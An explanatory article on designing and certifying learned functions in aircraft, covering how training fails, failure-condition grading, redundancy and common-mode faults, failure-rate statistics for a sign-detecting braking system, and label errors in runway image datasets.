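# Designing aviation AI systems to tolerate failures of learning

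## How learning fails, and how aircraft are designed for failure

In machine learning, engineers make software by supplying examples of a task, from which an algorithm derives a rule for performing it. Aviation engineers have proposed or built learned functions that find a runway in a camera image, detect other traffic, select an avoidance manoeuvre or predict when a part will wear out. A learned function can fail even when nothing in the aircraft has broken, because the computer can work as intended while running a bad rule.

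Aircraft designers have well-developed methods for coping with failure, and regulators enforce them through certification, the formal approval a design needs before it enters service. These methods were created for parts that wear out and programs that people write line by line. A learned function fits neither description well, which causes most of the difficulty in certifying one.

### From examples to a trained model

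In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, called a label. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of a joint project of aircraft makers, avionics firms, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a maintenance application in which each example is a stretch of sensor readings from past flight logs and its label records whether a failure followed. The model is often an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Given n examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the algorithm looks for weights w that make the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ),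 yᵢ) small, where f_w is the network and ℓ measures how far an output is from its label.

A large network can memorise its training examples, so a small error on them is little evidence that it will work on new inputs. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set. After each pass through it, they use the validation set to catch memorisation and adjust the settings. They keep the test set back until the end, then use it to estimate how the model will behave on new inputs. This estimate applies only to inputs similar to those in the test set.

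When training ends, designers can freeze the weights or let them keep changing in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats this choice as critical for safety. *Learned AI* is static while the aircraft operates. Engineers can assess it before use like any other part of the design, and if they later retrain it on data from service, the new version must go through safety assurance again. *Learning AI* keeps modifying itself in operation, so nobody can approve each version, and any assurance has to cover the learning process as well as its product. The FAA regards such assurance as a matter for research. Redman and colleagues had already concluded that the first commercial uses would be limited to fixed models, partly because a system that rewrites itself cannot be kept under configuration control, the practice of knowing exactly which version of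 a design is flying.

### The ways in which learning fails

The simplest failure is a model that never becomes accurate enough. There may be too little data, the network may be too small to express the rule, or the input may lack the necessary information. For example, a network that searches camera images for other aircraft might keep missing distant ones that cover only a few pixels, however long its developers train it. Testing reveals this kind of failure if someone has set the required accuracy as a number in advance. Even a successful model still makes some errors, and Redman and colleagues cite research on cars that concludes designers must assume a learned component will periodically fail.

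A more troublesome failure occurs when training ends normally and the test results look good, but the model has learned a wrong rule. "Improper learning" is a convenient name for this, although in learning theory the term refers to an algorithm that may return a rule from outside the class of rules it is judged against.

Errors and gaps in the training data are an obvious source of failure. An algorithm that minimises the difference between its outputs and the labels will fit wrong labels as readily as right ones, and nothing constrains its outputs where examples are lacking. The FAA roadmap mentions a system that monitors a pilot's health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others because of biases in its training data. The roadmap treats this as a safety defect because the designer has to show that the function works for the whole population of pilots. Errors and gaps usually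 arise by accident when the data is collected, but an attacker can also introduce them, which security researchers call data poisoning.

A model can also learn a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. Suppose nearly all the aircraft with failing bearings in the maintenance logs belonged to one older fleet, which had noisier vibration sensors. The model can then reach a low error in training by basing its warning on the sensor noise, which has nothing to do with bearings. It will also score well on a test set drawn from the same logs, because the coincidence holds there too. The defect appears only when the airline fits an old sensor to a healthy aircraft, or when a bearing fails on a newer aircraft.

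In other cases the model learned a rule that was right at the time, and the world then moved. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, discuss this under the name of dataset shift, and the forms they distinguish are easy to picture in the same maintenance system:

- In *covariate shift* the inputs change. The airline moves its fleet to a desert base, and the sensors record heat and dust that the old logs did not contain.
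- In *prior shift* the frequency of the answers changes, as when a better bearing makes failures rare.
- In *concept shift* the relation between input and answer changes. After an engine modification, a vibration that used to precede a failure may be harmless.

The change can also be small and local. Redman and colleagues point out that a scratched lens or a badly calibrated sensor may be enough to degrade a function that relies on images.

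An AI function that keeps learning in service can also change for the worse. An adaptive flight controller that receives readings from a faulty airspeed sensor might retune itself for an aircraft that behaves differently from the real one. The FAA roadmap describes systems that pick up "anomalous, ungeneralizable, or inaccurate information" while operating, and says such cases will need new kinds of mitigation. These cases are awkward because the function has changed since it was tested before delivery.

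A model can be accurate by its own measure and still be dangerous. Smith and colleagues imagine an uncrewed aircraft with a collision-avoidance function trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions and receives a score for each. The function learns to bank left because this is a legitimate, high-scoring way out of some encounters. Then another aircraft appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both aircraft to turn right. The other aircraft's human pilot does so, but the uncrewed aircraft banks left, which is the optimal manoeuvre according to its score. Smith and colleagues suggest that the cause might be unbalanced training data or tests that covered too few collision geometries. The score could equally be to blame, because it didn't account for the rule about turning right.

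The *operational design domain* (ODD) of a learned function is the stated range of conditions for which its designers have prepared and tested it. The term comes from the car industry, where it covers conditions such as geography, road type, speed and weather. Bello and colleagues distinguish the ODD, which applies to the learned part, from the operational domain of the whole system. In their account, the ODD determines which data developers must collect and what they must monitor in operation. A runway detector's ODD might state the distances, approach angles, light and visibility in which it has to work. Without such a boundary, developers could never finish preparing and testing the function, because airworthiness rules require equipment to perform as intended under all foreseeable operating conditions, and, as Redman and colleagues observe, these can be infinite in number.

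Even within the ODD, a model can receive an *out-of-distribution input*, which is one unlike those its developers trained it on. For example, if the ODD allows rain and dusk but the training images include no wet runway at dusk, the ODD is wider than the domain the model has learned.

### Grading failures

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for makers of transport aeroplanes, sets out how designers deal with failure in general. A *failure condition* is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft, its occupants or other people. Designers identify these conditions by working out what would happen if each function of the aircraft were lost or malfunctioned, and they grade each condition by severity. The grade determines how often the condition is allowed to occur and the *design assurance level* (DAL), which is how rigorously engineers must develop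 any item that can contribute to it.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins; distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
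| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or slight extra workload | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the general objective is that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could kill people, each is allowed a hundredth of that, which gives the strictest limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour. This probability is an average over the whole life of every aircraft of the type. If a thousand aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a condition exactly at the limit has roughly a 6 per cent chance of happening at least once in the fleet's 60 million hours. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement,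 and meeting them does not by itself show compliance.

The required level also depends on the type of aircraft. For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA roadmap suggests that level D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, graded the failures of a learned function this way. Their system, ADIMA, identifies a device connected to an aircraft computer from the device's current-voltage curve, and they tested it on light-emitting diodes (LEDs) for cabin and emergency lighting. If ADIMA detects nothing, the cabin lights stay off, which has no effect on safety because the emergency lights suffice. The same failure in the emergency lighting is hazardous. Mistaking a healthy LED for a broken one brings maintenance forward and counts as minor, while the reverse mistake counts as major. The system could also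 mistake another device for an LED and drive it as one, which the researchers graded as catastrophic because it could start a fire.

The same modest classifier can therefore fall anywhere on the scale, depending on which mistake it makes and what depends on its output. In the NASA presentation *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) gives the general rule that a machine-learning component may be safe in one system and unsafe in another, so safety is not an intrinsic property of the component.

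### Redundancy and containment

After grading the failure conditions, designers apply what the FAA circular calls the fail-safe concept. They assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however improbable that is, and design the system so that no such failure is catastrophic. The circular lists eleven techniques for this, including sound construction, crew warnings, safety margins and crew procedures, and states that one technique alone is seldom adequate.

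Redundancy is the best known of them. It means having more than one independent way of performing a function. Independence is essential because the probability that channels A and B both fail is P(A) × P(B given A). If two computers each break down once in 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails, so the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Together they meet the target for catastrophic failures, although neither does alone.

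Containment keeps the effects of a failure from spreading. Designers separate power supplies and wiring, isolate components physically, and partition software so that one program cannot disturb another on the same processor. The circular requires that no common cause affect both a part and the measures that contain its failure. A monitor that checks a learned function, or a backup that replaces it, must also meet this requirement.

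A *common-mode failure* occurs when failures assumed to be independent turn out to share a cause. The circular's examples of common causes include fluid contamination, localised fire, loss of a shared power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in requirements, design and implementation. Under the circular, any set of failures that the designer cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure.

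### Why a second copy does not help

A wrongly trained model has a *systematic fault*. The defect is already in the weights at delivery rather than arising at random in service, and every aircraft of the type carries the same weights. An input that triggers the defect therefore produces the same wrong answer in every copy.

In the formula for two channels, P(B given A) is therefore 1, not 10⁻⁵, when both channels run identical fixed networks on the same input, and the second channel gives no protection against bad training. Adding a third copy and taking a majority vote does not help, because the voter receives three identical outputs and raises no alarm, and the crew may well take the agreement for confirmation. Duplication still protects against a failed chip or corrupted memory, since these faults affect one box at a time.

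Two copies of one model looking at the same unfamiliar runway share their most likely reason for failing, even if each has its own camera. The images will differ slightly, and one network may err a moment before the other, but this does not help the designer much, because the designer must show that the copies fail independently. Under the circular's definition, their joint error is a single failure, and no single failure may have a catastrophic result.

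Luettig and colleagues conclude that parts of the ADIMA system must be both redundant and dissimilar, because the emergency lighting must not fail from a common cause. Smith and colleagues likewise recommend redundant implementations that are "sufficiently diverse", with monitors that detect disagreement between them. How much diversity is sufficient remains a hard question. Two networks of different design that learned from the same mislabelled images will tend to repeat the same errors, so dissimilar code achieves little unless the data, the sensor or the method also differs. The clearest example of dissimilarity is a backup that uses no learning.

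Ordinary software has the same property, since a programming error is present in every copy. Redman and colleagues explain that aviation safety assessments include no numerical reliability for software, which keeps such errors out of the probability calculation. The assessments instead assume that development at the assigned level of rigour gives enough confidence that no design error will contribute to a hazard. Errors in a trained model would seem to count as design errors too, but dealing with them this way is a problem because the required rigour consists largely of one technique.

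### The loss of traceability

Engineers trace requirements to code. For example, an aircraft may have to warn its crew when it descends below a certain height with the landing gear up. Engineers turn this into a requirement on the warning system, then into a requirement on its software (compare the height with a threshold, read the gear switch, sound the horn), and then into a few lines of code. At each step, a reviewer can explain why the lower level satisfies the one above it. Engineers also trace the code back to the requirements. Under DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, developers measure which parts of the code their requirement-based tests have exercised, and code that can't be traced to a requirement is suspect. Tracing in both directions supports the claim that the software does what the requirements specify and nothing else.

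For a learned function, the chain breaks at the top because nobody can write the detailed requirement. Engineers can easily require a system to recognise a runway, but specifying what a runway looks like in pixels is very hard. If they could do so, they might not need machine learning. A dataset replaces the missing specification, but Redman and colleagues judge it an inadequate substitute. It may be incomplete, it is not guaranteed to represent the possible inputs, and it gives no information about the potentially infinite number of cases it leaves out.

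Traceability also fails at the lowest level. The FAA roadmap describes a network with thousands of weights, each used in simple arithmetic, none of which an engineer can trace to a higher requirement. Measuring test coverage does not help either. The program that runs a network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, so testing it on a handful of images will exercise nearly all of the code but reveal almost nothing about whether the weights are right.

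Pruning shows how loosely the parts of a network relate to its function. Developers often delete the weights that contribute least to the output, and Redman and colleagues report that they can remove more than 90 per cent of a network with minimal effect on performance. They compare this to removing dead code to make unintended behaviour less likely. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because programmers remove code that no requirement calls for, whereas pruning removes weights that hardly affect measured performance. It could therefore remove a weight that matters only in some rare situation.

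Other established safety techniques also work less well for learned functions. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. The FAA notes that the anomalous behaviour of a learned function may not be identifiable, so engineers can list few of its failure modes.

Neogi argues that testing provides weaker evidence for learned components than for physical ones. Engineers can learn a lot about a metal bracket from a few load tests, because physical behaviour is continuous and a bracket that holds at two loads will normally hold at those in between. They cannot safely make the same inference about a network, because a slight change of input can produce a very different output. Neogi expects that a more rigorous development process will probably yield a better component, but holds that this correlation cannot be the only evidence.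 Relying on the volume of testing is also impractical at the highest level. Showing with 95 per cent confidence, from failure-free operation alone, that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous running.

Machine learning causes only a partial loss of traceability, and only in some uses. Conventional methods still apply to the hardware and to the program that executes the network, although, according to the FAA roadmap, they can trace these only to the definition of the network and not to the requirements above it. The problem hardly arises when engineers use learning only as a design aid, such as to tune the gains of a flight-control loop. They fix the resulting numbers in a conventional controller and verify it by conventional means, such as gain and phase margins, wherever the numbers came from. For a network that itself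 runs in flight, Redman and colleagues describe a "redistribution of confidence". The assurance that reviewers used to get from reading a program against its requirements must instead come chiefly from control over the data and from the design of the system around the model.

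## Emergency braking: how good a learned detector has to be

Pilots of taxiing aircraft use signs to stay out of places they must not enter, such as one-way taxiways and roads that cross the airfield. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) examines a system that finds such signs with a camera and a neural network. A safety assessment limits how often a function may fail, but developers measure a network's errors on individual images, and aviation guidance did not explain how to derive one from the other. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) adapts the braking example to fill that gap.

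### The system and its failure conditions

In Pai's version, a forward-facing camera sends video to a pre-processing step, which turns it into images like those in the network's training data. The network then classifies each image as containing a No Entry sign or not. A simple program collects twelve successive results and confirms a sign only if enough of them are positive. After a confirmation, the braking controller alerts the crew. It can also trigger the brakes, but Pai leaves braking out of the analysis. The network has learned to recognize only signs, so the system would not react to a baggage cart on the taxiway.

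The figure of twelve images depends on the time available. The design assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot who takes three seconds to react, and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. If the network first detects the sign from the required 85 metres, about 19 metres are left, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. At ten images a second, that is enough time for twelve images.

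Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues considered two failure conditions. The crew could lose the alert without knowing it, or the alert could malfunction. They graded both as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because pilots still look for the signs themselves and the alert is only a backup in case they are distracted. Pai divides malfunctions into false alerts and missing alerts. The earlier fault analysis treated a missing alert as a loss of the function. Pai considers this a mistake, because the network can overlook a sign while the whole system is switched on and healthy.

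The design assurance level a detector needs depends on how the aircraft uses its output. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a presentation from the Technical University of Munich, describes three possible uses of a related sign classifier. If it only announces signs to a pilot, it needs level D. If it can also make an emergency stop, which the pilot can override, it needs level C. In an aircraft that taxis without a pilot, the same kind of network needs level A or B.

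Pai derives no limit for false alerts or false braking, but research on cars suggests that false braking should have one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, requires the car to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It therefore treats both missed pedestrians and false braking, or "ghost braking", as hazards. Ghost braking can be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. Aircraft designers would have to reassess the hazard's severity because the speeds and following traffic differ, but they could not assume that braking is always safe.

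### From missed alerts to missed images

Pai starts from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition down to the events that could cause it. A fault in the warning system, the braking controller, other hardware or the sign detection is enough to make the alert malfunction. The probabilities of these faults roughly add up, so the sign detection can use only part of the total allowance. The 2024 study set that part at 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, then halved it to account for an average of two signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. Pai keeps this share, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one failure to confirm a sign in 5,000.

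The next step is to connect this limit to single images. Let p be the probability that the network misses a sign in one image, n the number of images considered together, and x the number of detections needed for a confirmation. The system fails to confirm the sign once the number of misses reaches y = n − x + 1. If each image is an independent trial with the same p, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

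P(no confirmation) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = y to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n images are misses. With n = 12 and x = 6, the system fails if the network misses seven or more images. Pai plots the formula and finds that it reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. To leave some margin, Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The allowable miss rate depends strongly on x. It would be about 9 per cent if the system needed seven detections instead of six, and about 18 per cent if it needed five.

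The main requirements that come out of this are:

| What the requirement applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole sign-detection component | Fails to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ taxi operations |
| Confirmation program | Confirms a sign on at least 6 detections out of 12 |
| Network, on each image | Misses a sign with probability of at most 0.1 |
| Network, on each group of 12 images | Misses at most a proportion of 0.187 (the expected number plus one standard deviation) |
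| Network, true error over all inputs | At most 0.124 |
| Network, on the test set | Finds at least 90 per cent of signs |

Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, an approximation that works best for rare events, and arrived at a miss probability of at most 0.19 with five detections needed. Pai finds the justification for these values weak. Putting them into the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

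Lowering x makes missed signs less likely but false alerts more likely, and Pai's calculation covers only missed signs. It assumes that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign, and Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they include false positives. As a rough illustration, suppose the network wrongly reports a sign, at random, in 10 per cent of images that contain none. The chance of six or more false detections in a group of twelve images is then about 1 in 1,850. Ten minutes of taxiing at ten images a second contain 500 such groups, so the crew would get a false alert on roughly one taxi in four. False alerts have far more chances to occur than misses, because a No Entry sign comes into view perhaps twice a flight.

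### Misses that come together

The network would have to find the sign 99.98 per cent of the time without the twelve images, but 90 per cent seems to be enough with them. Almost all of this reduction depends on the assumption that misses are independent.

If a detector misses 5 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses five in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But suppose the detector recognises every kind of obstacle except one, which it has never learned and which accounts for 5 per cent of encounters. It still misses 5 per cent of images overall, but it misses every image of that obstacle. The probability of five misses in a row is then about 5 per cent, which is 160,000 times higher than if the misses were independent.

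The same thing can happen with the sign detector. Two networks could each find 90 per cent of signs in the test images, as required, yet lead to very different failure rates. If the first misses images at random, the system fails to confirm about one sign in 20,000. If the second recognises every sign except those with a faded background, which make up a tenth of the signs it is shown, the system fails to confirm one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Even if only one sign in a hundred were of a kind the network had not learned, the failure rate would be 50 times the limit.

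Misses in successive images are likely to be correlated, because the images show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. A fixed network gives the same output for the same image, so only changes between images can turn a miss into a detection. Small changes may be enough in borderline cases, but they won't help much if the network has learned the wrong features for recognizing signs.

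Pai concedes that the images are not independent but defends the method because it only sets requirements. The argument is that random misses lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. On this argument, requirements derived for random misses are a tolerable minimum, and any network that meets them will also meet the safety limit. Pai adds that developers must verify the network on realistic, correlated images and may not use the binomial formula as evidence.

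This defence works only if developers verify the requirement directly on the whole component. The network that cannot recognise faded signs meets the per-image requirement but violates the safety limit. To find this problem, testers have to count failures per sign, not per image. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples would be enough to keep the measured error rate within a chosen tolerance of the true one. Twelve images from one approach to one sign are far from being twelve independent samples, so 26,393 video frames could contain far too few signs.

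The independence assumption becomes more dangerous as the safety target gets stricter. In Pai's formula, with six detections needed out of twelve, a network that misses 2 per cent of images has a failure probability just below 10⁻⁹. One unfamiliar type of sign at one airport could make that estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude, so a designer who relied on it might wrongly conclude that an ordinary image classifier is good enough to prevent a catastrophic failure.

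### What failure-free testing can show

Testing the complete system and counting its failures would avoid the assumption, but it cannot show that a system meets the strictest targets. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They model a program that processes K inputs per hour and fails on each with a small, constant probability p. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or very nearly 1 − e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

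A program with failure rate λ therefore survives a test of T hours without failing with probability e^(−λT). If λ is larger than about 3/T, this probability is below 5 per cent, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. So if testers see no failures in T hours, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/T. They need 3,000 failure-free hours to support the limit for a minor failure condition, 300,000 for a major one, 30 million for a hazardous one and, as mentioned earlier, three billion for a catastrophic one. If the program fails once during the test, the limit they can claim rises to about 4.7/T.

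Testing many copies of a system at once would still take too long. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. The copies would also need different inputs, or they would all repeat the same test.

Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation is even less reliable for a network. A programmer who corrects one line can usually tell what else the change affects, but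 retraining can alter any of the weights, including those that produced correct answers.

Faster testing can help when a system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even a very strict target needs only 1.3 years of testing. The sign detector is somewhat similar, because an aircraft passes few No Entry signs per flight and a computer can replay recorded approaches quickly. By the same rule of three, 15,000 independent approaches without a failed confirmation would support the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. At two signs per flight, this requires recordings from 7,500 flights. That is a lot of work for a minor function, but it is possible, provided the approaches differ in the ways that matter and someone checks that the answers are right. A target of 10⁻⁹ per approach would require three billion approaches.

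Assuming independence after a limited test is an old mistake in software engineering. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli also give an example in which three versions vote on the answer, each fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing will probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumes independence will calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true rate is about 10⁻⁵.

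### Listing failures whose causes are unknown

A failure modes and effects analysis starts with the ways a part can fail and works up to their effects, the opposite direction from a fault tree. For a mechanical valve, the failures might be "stuck open", "stuck closed" and "leaking", and engineers know from physics and service records what causes each one and how often it happens.

Engineers can still make part of this list for a learned detector, because it has few possible outputs. It can confirm a sign that isn't there, fail to confirm one that is, respond too late or not respond at all. Engineers can work out the effect of each failure without knowing anything about the weights. A missed sign has the same consequences whether the cause is a scratched lens or an unfamiliar shade of red. Knowing the effect is enough to grade the failure, decide what to tell the crew and specify a check on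 the output.

The analysis cannot list the inputs that trigger each failure, because engineers cannot identify them from the detector's weights. Without that list, engineers cannot estimate how often a failure will occur or tell whether the condition that makes the detector fail will also make its backup fail. An analysis can therefore look complete, with every wrong output in the table, while the entry for causes contains little more than "insufficient training".

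Networks that output a number are harder to analyse. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. Its networks use camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot steers accordingly. They assess failures separately for the whole system, for each subsystem that interprets images and for the network inside it. They also write requirements for handling unpredictable network behaviour, including one on the flight management system that receives the network's output. This is a sensible response to an incomplete list of causes, because limiting what the rest of the aircraft does with a bad estimate can work even if nobody foresaw the cause.

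An estimate of distance is almost never exactly right, so engineers also have to decide how large an error counts as a failure. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, proposes an "exceedance rate", which measures how often the error is above a set threshold. Engineers have to base the threshold on the aircraft and where it operates, because an error of one metre may be harmless on a wide runway but serious on a narrow one.

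Pai would deal with abnormal inputs earlier, when defining the operational design domain. In conventional airborne software, engineers treat a program's failure to handle abnormal inputs as a defect in its requirements, and Pai argues that they should do the same for networks. Developers would have to include abnormal and extreme inputs in the domain and count the resulting errors towards the 0.124 limit. This would bring more failures into the calculation, but only if someone had thought of the abnormal inputs.

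### The dispute over failure rates

All these calculations assume that a trained model can meaningfully be given a probability of failure, and aviation engineers disagree about this. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Pai (2023) reported that the question had become controversial in the joint American and European committee writing guidance for learned components. A draft from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted failure modes and failure rates for machine-learning models. Pai thought this contradicted the agency's position that software has neither.

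The case against assigning failure rates to software is that software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli write that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. A fixed network is a program in this sense. Fault trees conventionally leave out software errors, so Pai knowingly departs from recommended practice by including the network's errors.

The argument for assigning failure probabilities to software is that its inputs vary unpredictably, even if the program does not. Butler and Finelli also make this point, and Pai uses it to define the failure probability of a model f as Σ 1_f(x) Pr(x). Here Pr(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The sum is the share of inputs the model gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs.

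The definition applies equally well to ordinary software, so it doesn't explain why EASA should treat neural networks differently. A better reason is that programmers try to remove every known error before delivery, whereas the developers of a network usually deliver it knowing that it gets some test images wrong. They cannot claim that the network is correct, so they need a way to state how wrong it may be.

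In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood argues that engineers can assess the reliability of software but can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims. IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that declines to endorse methods for predicting reliability from features of the development process, such as the rate at which engineers find defects, because the results do not deserve confidence. That criticism does not apply directly to error rates measured on representative inputs.

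The sign detector only has to meet a failure-rate limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which a large but feasible test could check. The failure rate is therefore useful both for setting the requirement and for checking it. A limit of 10⁻⁹ can serve only as a target, since no test could confirm it.

Dataset shift can make even a well-measured rate outdated, so Pai ties the rate to a period over which developers expect the input distribution to stay stable.

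## Runway images: training data that is wrong, incomplete or tampered with

Developers measure a detector's error rate by comparing its answers with labels, so wrong labels can spoil the measurement as well as the training. Public datasets for finding runways in camera images show how this can happen. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) released one of the first, *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection). It supports research on vision-based landing, in which an aircraft uses a forward-facing camera to estimate its position relative to the runway. In a typical design, one network draws a box around the runway, a second finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and a conventional program calculates the aircraft's position from the corners.

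### How the images are made and labelled

LARD's training set contains 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports, or about 450 images per runway. All of them come from Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders views of the ground from satellite imagery. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 40 other airports and 103 real ones from landing videos on the web. Real images made up 0.6 per cent of the original dataset. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of real images in LARD as 1,800, which reflects a later expansion.

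Synthetic images are popular because flights are expensive and photographing runways in bad conditions can be dangerous. They also take little work to label. For LARD, a person marks the four corners of each runway once, as points on the Earth's surface. For every image, a program uses the virtual camera's position and direction to convert the corners into coordinates centred on the camera. It then converts those into pixels using the camera's field of view and optical centre. The real videos came without this camera information, so people had to click on the corners in every frame.

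Because each runway is marked only once, any error in a corner's coordinates recurs in all 450 or so images of that runway. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) checked LARD against a list of data quality requirements and concluded that automatic projection directly satisfies the requirement for accurate labels. But projection only guarantees that the arithmetic is right, so the labels can still be wrong if the coordinates are.

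In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they built a larger successor, with about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports. They started from an open database of runway corners and found that its points were usually a few metres off, and sometimes more where maintenance crews had repainted the markings. Their five image sources, three based on satellite pictures and two on flight simulators, also placed the same runway in slightly different positions, so coordinates that were right for one source could be wrong for another.

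To fix this, they made a corrected database for each source. They rendered a view from directly above each runway end, discarded unusable pictures by hand, and used a detector to find the corners, which they converted back into ground coordinates. The detector was itself a neural network, trained on 500 hand-labelled images. Any consistent bias in it would end up in the labels of the whole dataset.

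### A test set that repeats the mistake

Suppose the labelling program has the wrong value for the camera's optical centre and places every runway corner three pixels too far left. LARD 2.0's images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, which gives a focal length of 512 / tan 30°, or about 887 pixels. Near the middle of the image, three pixels span 3/887 radians, or 0.19 degrees.

The network will learn this offset because nothing in the training data contradicts it. If y is the true horizontal position of a corner in image x, its label is y − 3, and the prediction that minimises the average squared error is E[y | x] − 3. Random labelling errors tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but this error is the same in every image, so more data would only make the network reproduce it more precisely.

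The developers then test the network on runways it has never seen, using labels from the same program. The offset is in both the predictions and the labels, so it cancels out when the developers compare them. If the predictions also scatter randomly with a standard deviation of two pixels, the developers will measure a typical (root-mean-square) error of two pixels. The true figure is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 pixels, because the predictions are also an average of three pixels too far left.

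In flight, the runway appears further left than it is. If the aircraft takes its heading from another instrument, the landing system will estimate that the aircraft is too far right and steer it left. The error in its estimated position is 20 metres at a distance of six kilometres and just under a metre at 280 metres, the nearest point in LARD 2.0's range. A three-metre error in the ground coordinates, by contrast, would cause a position error that did not shrink as the aircraft approached. It would shift the label by less than half a pixel at six kilometres, too little to notice, but by more than nine pixels at 280 metres.

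To catch either mistake, developers need test labels made without the labelling program or the corner database used for the training set. Dividing the data by airport, as Bougacha and colleagues did, prevents a network from passing the test by remembering particular runways, but it doesn't make the labels independent, because the same procedure produced them for both halves. The problem is the same as when two copies of one network agree on a wrong answer, except that with the labels, the shared cause affects the evidence for safety.

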